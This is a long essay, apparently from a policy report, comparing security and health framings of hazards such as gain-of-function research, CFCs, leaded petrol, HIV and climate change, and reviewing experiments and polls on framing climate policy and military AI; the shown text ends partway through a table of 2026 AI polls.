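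The United States Government (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could do serious harm to society. An independent board must first review any project that might fall into this category, normally within 90 days. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose their federal funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover private research without federal support, because the president would need Congress to change the law to include it. Purely computational work is also exempt unless it involves a foreign institution or person on a list of concern.

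NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind, and justifies it by citing the danger to American lives and to the nation. The policy itself refers to the greatest risks to "our Nation's security." The government thus used a security frame, alongside a health frame, to limit research it had funded. The policy also denies federal funding to life-science research in countries of concern.

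After 2001, American politicians used the danger of germs to justify more research, but in 2026 they used it to justify less. The earlier warnings were mainly about foreign terrorists, while the later ones were also about accidents in government-funded laboratories. Wæver complained that security language makes people look for threats abroad, but the 2026 policy suggests that it doesn't always do so. The policy still lets agency heads request a faster review of a borderline project that is "critical to national security", if the likely benefits exceed the risks.

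Scientists disagree about whether the limit is good policy. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and training, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the wording is so unclear that the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

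According to Huxiu, the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half concerning tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. The suspension lasts until agencies issue their own guidance and set up the new reviews. CIDRAP reported in July that the policy was due to start in mid-November, but under the policy's text agencies have 180 days to write the guidance, so the deadline is in mid-January 2027.

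## Ozone, leaded petrol, HIV and climate change: hazards with little military use

Armies wanted hydrogen bombs and, for a time, germ weapons, so it is hard to separate the effect of how these weapons were presented from the effect of military demand. If presenting a technology as a health or environmental hazard reliably leads to limits, it should do so most easily for hazards like the chemicals once used in spray cans, which defence ministries have little reason to protect. Security language should also put the armed forces in charge of a problem even when they have nothing to build, if such language is enough on its own.

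### How spray cans damaged the ozone layer

Chemists at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s as a refrigerant that was cheap and did not poison anyone. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays, insulating foam and solvents. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out in 1974 where they would end up. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine, which then reacts with ozone:

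- Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>
- ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

A chlorine atom from a CFC is not used up when it destroys an ozone molecule, so it can destroy thousands more. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, which gave campaigners a simple health argument against deodorant sprays that contained CFCs.

Presenting CFCs as a health hazard brought quick results at first, but progress then stopped. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax, a large consumer-goods company, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, and the American government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but in 1982 and 1983 it lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent.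 Pressure for wider rules then faded, although CFCs were still presented as a health hazard.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, much faster than predicted. Researchers still disagreed about the cause, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of a "hole" caught the public's attention as a declining trend could not have.

### Counting skin cancers in the White House

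The National Security Archive (2024) has published records of the argument that followed inside Ronald Reagan's administration. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a treaty to halve CFC production. The Interior Department and several economic agencies thought this would hurt American industry, and some officials began to question the science again.

In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths and bring benefits about 100 times the costs. A further 30 percent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, only 7 percent of the total. The cabinet was fighting mainly over this second cut, which the council also thought was worth making. In June Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA on every disputed point.

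The National Security Archive calls Reagan's reasons for supporting the treaty something of a mystery. The Secretary of State, George Shultz, had lobbied for it. Officials also expected that, without a treaty, the courts would force the EPA to restrict American producers alone, so even someone who cared only about industry had a reason to prefer one.

In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFC production by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

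### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, with about a quarter of the world's capacity, had argued for delay for years, but in September 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the change partly to money. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but only if governments restricted CFCs. Customers could afford the difference because the refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. If it were 1 percent, for example, the substitute would raise the price by 4 to 9 percent.

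Profit alone doesn't explain the timing. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont had identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. CFCs had not been highly profitable since the late 1970s, yet DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives in the early 1980s. By 1986 the ozone hole had made strict regulation look likely, and DuPont's own scientists had calculated that growing CFC production would cause serious ozone loss. The health argument probably made regulation credible, and the substitutes gave DuPont a reason not to fight it.

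In the game between two states, the value of a lead over a rival, *L*, was close to zero for CFCs. A government should then restrain itself whenever the harm *h* exceeds the ordinary benefit *g*. Substitutes reduced *g*, since a country could give up CFCs and still keep its food cold, and the ozone hole raised estimates of *h*. Both changes favoured a limit, and they came at nearly the same time.

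The American armed forces did use these chemicals to clean electronics and put out fires in tanks and aircraft. But they could use something else, and their rivals were giving up the same chemicals, so the armed forces helped to develop replacements.

### What the treaty achieved

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that supports the Montreal Protocol. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their levels before the hole appeared.

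Ozone recovers slowly because some CFCs last for a century. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that it will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Weather can make this recovery hard to see. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite measurements began in 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around the pole. To separate recovery from the effects of weather, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, compared ozone changes at different altitudes and times of year with the pattern that falling chlorine should produce, and found that they matched.

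The EPA estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin-cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and NOAA estimates that controlling them will avoid 0.5 to 1 °C of warming by mid-century, compared with an extreme scenario in which emissions kept growing by at least 3 percent a year.

Outsiders can detect some cheating by sampling the air, as they can with nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Scientists noticed unexpected emissions of one CFC, traced at least half of them to a single region, and then saw them fall substantially. But the monitoring network has gaps, and in November 2026 the treaty's members could not agree how to fill them. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that continuing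 industrial emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

### Whose success was it?

Supporters of either theory can cite the Montreal Protocol. Many scholars treat it as environmental regulation, which would make it a case of a health frame leading to a limit. Sears, in a comparison of warnings about humanity's survival, classifies it as a successful macrosecuritization, in which the great powers accepted that ozone depletion threatened everyone.

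The American record fits regulation better than macrosecuritization. Some campaigners did speak of an emergency. David Doniger said in 1986 that without immediate cuts the world would face something that made Chernobyl look like "a trash fire at the county dump". But Reagan's economists weighed deaths against costs, as they might have done for seat belts, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in the usual way, as Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalled. Jessica Mathews's well-known article, discussed in Hough's *Securitizing the Environment in Human Terms* (2026), argued that ozone depletion should be a matter of state security, but it appeared in 1989, two years after governments had agreed to the limit. To show that macrosecuritization produced the agreement, a historian would need evidence that, before they signed, leaders believed humanity's survival was at stake.

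### Seventy years of leaded petrol in America

Thomas Midgley, who led the development of CFCs, had earlier discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. People already knew lead was poisonous, and a chemist warned the US Public Health Service about the new additive in 1922, before drivers could buy it. In 1924 several workers who made it became violently insane and died. Some cities and states banned leaded petrol.

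The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington in May 1925. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) gives its purpose as deciding "whether or not there is a public health question" in the manufacture, distribution or use of leaded petrol. The companies said there was not. They argued that the deaths showed a need for safer factories and that the fuel contained too little lead to harm an ordinary driver. They too presented lead as a health hazard, but only to their own workers, which called for better ventilation rather than a ban.

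The conference passed the problem to a committee, which had about seven months to assess the danger from retail sale and general use. The committee examined drivers and garage workers and found no good grounds for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's use (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926, *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*). It also warned that slower harm might appear later, and asked for more research. Scientists paid by the lead industry did most of that research for the next four decades. *'Gift of God'*, a history of the controversy, reports that health officials and scientists came under pressure to play down the danger.

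The limit finally came in the 1970s, and concern for health was only one reason for it. Carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants, and lead ruins the converters, so filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol. General Motors had helped found the company that sold the lead additive, but it had disposed of its share in 1962, so it could now support removing lead without hurting its own business. From 1973 the EPA also ordered refiners to reduce lead to protect public health, and a court upheld the rules when they were challenged.

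In 1985, two years before the decision on CFCs, another cost-benefit analysis helped persuade the Reagan administration to cut the amount of lead permitted in petrol by about 90 percent. Average levels of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after the conference. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

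Leaded petrol is a serious problem for the idea that a health frame reliably brings limits. Qualified people warned of the health risk early, and any country could have protected its own citizens without waiting for a treaty. Military demand does little to explain the failure, because the campaign against leaded petrol had failed more than a decade before the Second World War, when air forces relied on leaded fuel.

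Engineers knew in the 1920s that alcohol also reduced knocking, so the lack of a substitute doesn't explain the delay in removing lead from petrol. General Motors could patent the use of lead but not ordinary alcohol, whereas DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs. A substitute seems to help most when a powerful company wants to sell it.

### HIV at the Security Council

HIV is a useful test of whether security language gives the armed forces control of a health problem. The comparison with dangerous technologies is limited, because HIV is a virus and no government had to decide whether to build it.

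In July 2000 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1308, which says that the AIDS pandemic, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". Its requests were modest. It asked for better training of peacekeepers in preventing HIV and encouraged countries to offer their troops voluntary testing. Scholars often cite the resolution as the moment when HIV became a security issue. Rushton doubts that it is a strong sign of successful securitization, and finds that UN bodies never came to discuss the disease mainly as a security issue.

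In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), Stefan Elbe weighed the benefits and dangers of presenting the disease as a security threat. Doing so could bring money and attention, but it could also shift the response from charities and patients' groups to "military and intelligence organizations" able to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Governments might give scarce drugs to soldiers and officials first. Presenting the disease as an overwhelming threat might also undo years of work to reduce fear of people who have it.

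Elbe also saw benefits, arguing in an article for the French institute IFRI that recognising AIDS as a security issue would help match the response to the scale of the problem. Soldiers were at high risk of catching HIV and passing it on, so armed forces could reduce transmission by changing how they looked after their own people.

Funding rose after President George W. Bush proposed in 2003 to spend $15 billion over five years on AIDS abroad, far more than any earlier programme. The security argument may have helped, but it is hard to say how much, because Bush called the programme "a work of mercy", religious groups had lobbied for it, and the price of generic treatment had recently fallen from more than $10,000 per patient a year to a few hundred dollars. The State Department coordinated the programme, and the Pentagon's part was mostly to help other countries' armed forces prevent and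 treat HIV.

The fear about civil liberties was reasonable, but governments can restrict people with HIV without calling the virus a security threat. Between 1987 and 2010, the United States barred foreigners with HIV from entering. It adopted the ban as a public-health measure thirteen years before the resolution.

### What defence ministries did about the climate

People who call climate change a security issue can mean different things. *Securitising Climate Change* (2013), a working paper from the ClimaSec project in Germany, contrasts the argument that droughts and migration will cause wars with the argument that a warmer climate threatens humanity. Only the first argument fits a narrow security frame, and it is the one that gives the military an obvious role.

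Rita Floyd's *Security and the Environment* (2010) examines how the Clinton administration treated environmental problems as a matter of national security in the 1990s. The Pentagon gained a senior official for "environmental security", cleaned up polluted bases and worked with foreign armed forces on environmental projects. Floyd concludes that the security establishment, which needed new tasks after the Cold War, benefited most. After George W. Bush's administration dropped the security language, the environment mostly fell off the agenda instead of returning to the lively democratic debate Wæver might have hoped for.

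*The Securitisation of Climate Change* (Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann, 2016) compares four countries. In the United States, think tanks and retired officers presented climate change as a danger to the state. Defence planners studied which bases might flood, how melting ice would open the Arctic and whether troops could use less fuel. They did not take over climate policy, and the security argument did not persuade the Senate to pass a cap on emissions in 2010. In Germany, speakers emphasised the risk to individuals more, especially in poor countries, and their arguments supported foreign aid and cuts in emissions. Mexico's debate was more political and had some influence on its climate law. In Turkey, the security argument hardly caught on.

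The comparison supports the claim in *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* that different security arguments have different consequences. But the comparison can't show that the arguments caused the policies, because Germany had a strong Green Party and an ambitious climate policy before most of this debate began.

In *Securitizing Climate Change*, Brito argues that the European Union has presented climate change as a security threat without taking extraordinary measures. The EU has still capped much of its industrial pollution through ordinary legislation.

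So security language did bring in the armed forces, but they mostly protected their own bases and prepared for the consequences of climate change. Meanwhile, the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about a fifth between 2007, when the Security Council first debated the climate, and 2024. The military's interest was also easy to reverse. In 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed climate work as a distraction from fighting wars, and the Pentagon cancelled research on climate change.

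### Something to build after all

Solar geoengineering could change this, because it is a technology that a government could build. The best-known proposal is *stratospheric aerosol injection*, in which aircraft would release tiny particles that reflect some sunlight back into space. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. Estimates put the cost of a modest programme at a few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford alone.

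Injecting particles into the stratosphere would also bring back the problem of ozone loss. The particles provide surfaces on which chlorine reacts, and NOAA warns that they could deepen the Antarctic ozone hole and delay its recovery. ScienceAlert describes simulations in which twenty years of injection cools the world by 0.5 °C but returns October ozone over Antarctica to its low 1990 level.

A security frame could push a government towards this technology in two ways. A leader who declares the climate an emergency needs a measure that works quickly, and cutting emissions takes decades. A government might also want the technology because it fears that a rival will control the world's temperature first. The game with a single harm *h* for both states fits badly here, because one country might gain from cooling while its neighbour loses rain. The country that gains would have less reason to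 hold back, and its neighbour might regard the aircraft as hostile.

So far this is speculation. No government has deployed the technology, and there is little public evidence that armed forces want it as a weapon, perhaps because nobody can aim it at one country.

An older case suggests the opposite. The American military secretly seeded clouds over Vietnam and Laos from 1967 to 1972, hoping rain would wash out enemy supply routes. After the operation became public, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a convention, which opened for signature in 1977 and bans hostile changes to the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. The two governments had discussed the weather as a potential weapon, yet still agreed to limit its use. They gave up little, since cloud seeding had been of limited military use and the convention still permits peaceful geoengineering.

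### Is military usefulness the missing condition?

These cases suggest that a security frame leads a state to build a technology only if officials think it would be useful in war, which is a narrower claim than the original one. The table sorts some of the cases by their main frame and by how much military value the government involved saw at the time.

| | Officials saw much military value | Officials saw little military value |
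|---|---|---|
| **Mainly a security frame** | American atomic bomb, 1940s: built. Soviet biological weapons, 1970s: built | American biological weapons, 1969: given up. Climate change at the Pentagon: planning for floods and conflict |
| **Mainly a health frame** | Nuclear tests, 1954–1963: moved underground while arsenals grew | CFCs: limited after 13 years. Leaded petrol: limited after nearly 50 years |

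States built weapons when officials saw much military value in them, whichever frame dominated public debate, and did not when officials saw little. So the narrower claim holds, but the frame matters less than its supporters suggest. Seven well-known cases can't settle the question, especially since scholars tend to study dramatic cases.

The condition could also become circular. If a historian decides that a weapon was useful because a government built it, no case can count against the claim. Evidence of usefulness has to come from what officials wrote before they decided whether to build it. Even then, usefulness is partly a matter of belief, as the superpowers' disagreement over biological weapons showed. A frame might change that belief.

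The differences in outcome among hazards with little military value have a lot to do with how much producers stood to lose. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and many of the companies and countries that produce them would lose most of their income if the world stopped using them. The contrast between ozone and climate change is therefore weak evidence about which frame works better.

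The dispute over aerosols in the 1970s comes closer to a fair test. European governments heard the same scientific warning as the American government but rejected a ban like the American one, so presenting CFCs as a health hazard was evidently not enough to secure a ban. Industry interests still complicate the comparison, because European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays while DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. That loss gave the American producers a reason to want rules that would bind their competitors too.

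## Experiments and surveys: what frames do to public opinion

Experimenters can test on a small scale how the framing of a danger affects opinion. They randomly assign people to read either a health article or a security article about the same danger. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a clear difference in their survey answers probably comes from what they read. Historians can't run this test on past events, for example by repeating the 1970s with spray cans described as a threat to national security.

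These experiments, like opinion polls, measure what people feel and prefer. At most, they show whether a frame changes the minds of voters, whose support a government may need. They don't show which agency takes charge of a technology or whether a government builds it.

### Three articles about the climate

In December 2010, American researchers gave each of 1,127 adults one of three articles about climate change. Each described the risks of climate change, and the benefits of acting on it, for the environment (376 readers), national security (351) or public health (400). The articles were all about 610 words long and had the same structure. Participants clicked on the sentences that made them hopeful and those that made them angry, and the researchers counted the clicks.

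The researchers had already sorted participants into six groups by their views on climate change, from "alarmed" to "dismissive". After allowing for these groups, the health article produced the most hope and the least anger, and the security article the least hope and the most anger. The difference in hope was only marginally significant.

The security article angered the doubtful and dismissive groups, which lean conservative, more than either of the other articles did, although many campaigners had expected a security argument to win over conservatives. The two sentences that angered these groups most were both about national security, and one reported that a Pentagon review treated global warming as a key issue. The alarmed readers also clicked on more sentences that made them angry in the security article, but they were probably angry about the danger rather than the article.

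The health article may have done well because it contained an appealing proposal, rather than because of its health frame. Of its readers, 57 percent marked as hopeful a sentence about redesigning towns so that people could walk and cycle more safely, an idea that might appeal even to someone who doesn't care about the climate. With only one article for each frame, the experiment can't separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the proposal. Readers can also feel hopeful about an article without supporting any particular law.

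### From feelings to policies

McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, asked about policies directly. In early 2014 they gave 1,591 Americans a short news article about cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Some versions added about 300 words on the benefits for national security, public health, the economy or the care of God's creation. Half of the versions ended with the kind of opposing message readers meet in real life, a passage denying that humans are changing the climate.

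The security article did persuade people of its main point. Its readers rated the effect of emissions cuts on national security one point higher on a seven-point scale than people who read the plain article. With the denial passage added, the difference was still two-thirds of a point. The health article raised ratings of the effect on public health by only about a third of a point, and with the denial passage added, that difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Readers probably had less to learn from the health article, because most already thought cutting emissions was good for health.

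But neither article detectably increased support for cutting emissions. People who learn that a policy would help national security don't necessarily want it more. The denial passage had a larger effect. The regression results imply that it lowered support by about 0.6 of a point among the most conservative readers and hardly changed it among the most liberal. The participants were paid online volunteers, who were more liberal and better educated than Americans in general, so the passage might have lowered support more in a representative sample.

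McCright and colleagues also describe an earlier test by Lockwood, which compared presenting climate policy as a matter of energy security with presenting it as a matter of climate change. The security frame raised support for expanding renewable energy, but not for energy-efficiency regulations or aid to developing countries. This gives some support to the idea that security framing favours building over regulation, though it is only one result and concerns energy rather than weapons.

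A newer experiment, however, found that a security justification made no difference to support on average. Lindahl et al. (2026) showed people in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden identical policies, justified by either climate change or energy security. The researchers had expected the security version to win more support. Its effect varied between groups, which they had defined by the crisis each person thought most important.

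An average effect of zero can hide large effects that cancel out across groups. *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* compared three kinds of security frame in the United States and found a similar pattern. A frame about dependence on foreign energy had the strongest effect, which was positive for Republicans and negative for Democrats. That frame might still help a campaigner who needs a few more Republican votes.

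Health messages have done well in large international tests, but mostly against messages about topics other than security. *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support* reports an experiment with 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, Britain and the United States. Messages about health or the environment won more support for climate policy than messages about the economy or migration, but the experiment had no security message. Changemakr Asia's *Climate Health Risks Drive Stronger Public Support for Government Action* describes a randomised test of 16 messages in which health concerns resonated in all four countries studied. The other messages were about jobs, nature and living costs. One of the organisations behind that test, the Wellcome Trust, funds health research and so has an interest in the result.

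Supporting a climate policy is also different from accepting emergency measures, which securitization requires. Young Germans whose school textbooks were alarmist about climate change were more likely to think it called for extraordinary measures. But the books were not assigned at random, so the pupils may have differed in other ways.

### Who delivers the message

Perhaps the 2010 security article angered sceptical readers because they didn't believe its writer cared about national security. If so, they should respond better to the same argument from a soldier.

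Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, tested messages about climate change on 1,850 Americans recruited online. One warned that climate change could cause migration and war over land or water, and another warned of floods, droughts and wildfires. The researchers attributed each message to military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or nobody in particular.

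Readers were more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security when a warning about it was attributed to military leaders, whether the warning concerned security or the environment. But the security message did not increase support for laws promoting renewable energy when it came from military leaders, and it reduced support when it came from climate scientists. Republican leaders were rather effective messengers, perhaps because readers didn't expect such warnings from them. Among Republican readers, for example, an environmental warning from their own party's leaders strengthened the belief that climate change threatened the environment, while the same warning from Democratic leaders made more of them call climate change a hoax.

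Some of these findings are probably due to chance. The design allowed 56 comparisons in the full sample (eight combinations of message and named source, across seven questions), and Bolsen and colleagues reported results that reached the 10 percent significance level. If the sources made no difference, five or six comparisons would be expected to reach that level by chance. They report about a dozen, so there is probably a real effect somewhere, but relying on any single result would be unwise.

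A larger experiment also supports the idea of matching the message to the messenger. *A Call to Arms for Climate Change?* (2020) found that conservatives expressed more concern about climate change when members of the armed forces presented it as a security problem, although concern is not the same as support for a law.

Matthew Eitel, then a student at Indiana University, ran an online experiment with 1,115 people. An article presenting climate change as a security threat raised support for climate policies among Democrats and independents, but lowered it among Republicans, as did an article presenting it as a health threat. Republicans supported one of the policies, moving military bases threatened by flooding, as much as everyone else until they read an article that gave climate change as the reason. Forty-five percent of the Republicans had little or no confidence in public-health officials,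 compared with 17 percent of the Democrats, so a health frame may have lost some of its broad appeal since the COVID-19 pandemic.

Thierry Balzacq's criticism of the Copenhagen School, that the speaker and the audience matter as well as the words, fits the evidence here well. The effect of a security frame on support for a policy varies. People may believe a general who warns about a technology but not a scientist who uses the same words.

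### An arms-race experiment from 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran an early experiment on how frames affect opinions about AI. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, so most participants had probably thought little about the subject. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The other three groups each read one further message:

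- The *nationalist* message said that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked government memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The *war-risk* message said that the two countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk's warning that national competition over AI was the "most likely cause of World War Three".
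- The *common-humanity* message gave the same account of the danger, word for word, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking. He warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also said that researchers could create it for the good of the world.

Participants then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The table uses the weighted answers from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

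| Message | Agreed with more military investment | Disagreed with it | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Only the war-risk message had a statistically detectable effect, and only on support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement "by 27%", which is easy to misread as percentage points. The share of people who agreed fell by about 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by 6.

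The 27 percent seems to refer to the average answer, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Among people who gave an opinion, the average was about 0.62 in the control group and 0.43 in the war-risk group, which is 31 percent lower. Counting every "don't know" as an average answer gives a fall from 0.61 to 0.45, or 27 percent. Either way, opinion moved by less than a fifth of a point on a scale four points long. The report's summary describes this better when it says that the message "slightly decreases" support.

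Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, although the accounts of the danger were identical, so the difference must come from the quotations or from chance. Musk blamed the competition, which gave anyone who believed him a reason to oppose spending more to stay ahead. Hawking blamed the technology and ended with the good it could do, so a reader could agree with him and still want America to build it first. That would fit the theory, since a warning about AI in general need not change what people think about a rival. Musk may also simply have been more persuasive on this subject in 2018.

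Chance is a serious possibility because the experiment involved six comparisons, with three messages each tested on two statements. If the messages had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5 percent level. The experiment could also easily have missed small effects, since each group had only about 430 people with an opinion on military investment.

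Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had just read about an arms race with China, so it tested only the effect of adding more security framing. The results therefore don't show that nationalist messages are ineffective. A better test would have some participants read nothing about a rival.

The participants also didn't see investment and cooperation as opposites. Their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The correlation was slightly more negative (−0.12) among those who read the war-risk message, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. The center's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* suggests that future messages should explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely.

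In the more recent *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans messages that presented AI's effects on the environment as good or bad. The positive message lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising it. Environmental messages can therefore help those who want to build a technology if they present it as a remedy rather than a source of harm. The experiment didn't include a security frame, so it can't show whether an environmental warning would do better than a warning about China.

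### Seeing more risk and wanting more military AI

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) wrongly predicted, before collecting their data for *Beyond Killer Robots*, that people who think AI is dangerous would oppose giving it to armies.

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also said how far they expected AI to bring benefits, such as economic growth, and risks, such as unemployment, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

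Each extra point of perceived benefit, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.45 points more support for military AI, and each extra point of hawkishness (willingness to use military force) with 0.17 points more. Perceived risk also went with more support, by 0.10 points for each extra point (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.12). The estimates control for the other attitudes, so among people who saw the same benefits and were equally hawkish, those who saw more risk still tended to be more supportive. The effect of perceived risk is small. Moving from the lowest to the highest perceived risk would add about 0.6 points of support, compared with 2.7 for perceived benefit.

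Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations and say their survey can't show which is right. One is the logic of an arms race. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous may also think other countries are developing it, and conclude that their own army needs it. In the game between two states, they would be raising their estimates of both the harm *h* and the value of a lead *L*. A warning about the risks of AI could then fail to reduce support for building it, or even increase that support.

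Alternatively, the risk questions may partly measure how important people think AI is. Someone who expects AI to change everything may give high scores for its benefits, risks and military uses.

The survey gives only modest support to the arms-race explanation. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support for military AI in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. Distrust of China made no clear difference in any country, even in Taiwan and the United States, where one would most expect it to matter. The link between perceived risk and support was also fairly similar across countries with very different rivals.

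Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to almost anything. This could also explain why confidence in the international order was associated with more support for military AI, which again contradicted the researchers' prediction. An experiment that warned people about AI's risks, mentioning a rival to only some of them, would help decide between these explanations.

Respondents' support depended on how armies used AI, and the system that killed without human intervention was the least popular use in every country. People who thought it wrong in principle for machines to make life-and-death decisions were less likely to accept that system, but their objection hardly affected their average rating of the six uses. A campaign against autonomous weapons could therefore find public support even if a campaign against military AI in general did not.

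### Safety rules or beating China

Telling people that a rival is building a weapon seems to affect their opinions more than anything in the 2018 experiment did. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 39 percent of Americans supported building AI weapons, and 53 percent supported it if another country was building them.

The simple game doesn't predict this, because a state's best choice in it doesn't depend on what its rival does. The 14-point difference suggests that at least one American in seven would hold back only if others did. If governments felt the same way, mutual restraint would be easier to sustain than in the game, provided each could see that the other was holding back. Some respondents may instead have reasoned that a weapon must be worth having if another country wants it.

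Polls in 2026 seem to differ on how much Americans value leadership in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing AI, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats. Three times as many Americans said China was ahead as said the United States was. The research organisation RAND reported wider support for U.S. leadership in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, and concluded that Americans care strongly about keeping their country's competitive edge over China.

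Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters chose stricter rules for AI even if that could mean giving up the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents were. In the Semafor article *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) describes another poll with a similar result. The Human Artistry Campaign commissioned that poll and has an interest in the result, since the coalition includes actors, musicians and writers whose jobs AI threatens.

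Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that makes it harder for respondents to give the answer that sounds best. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge of writing the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each affected people's choices.

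Proposals that aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that aimed at innovation, about four times the difference made by either of the other features. This figure understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about six times in ten. The preference was about as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in workplaces and policing, even though the introduction to the warfare questions mentioned battlefield advantage. In China, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

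International rules were more popular than national ones overall, especially for warfare. But Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, and an agreement to limit military AI would depend heavily on those two countries.

Much of the apparent conflict between the polls comes from what the questions asked people to give up.

| Survey | What the question mentioned | Result |
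|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | American leadership, with no cost | 43% called it extremely or very important |
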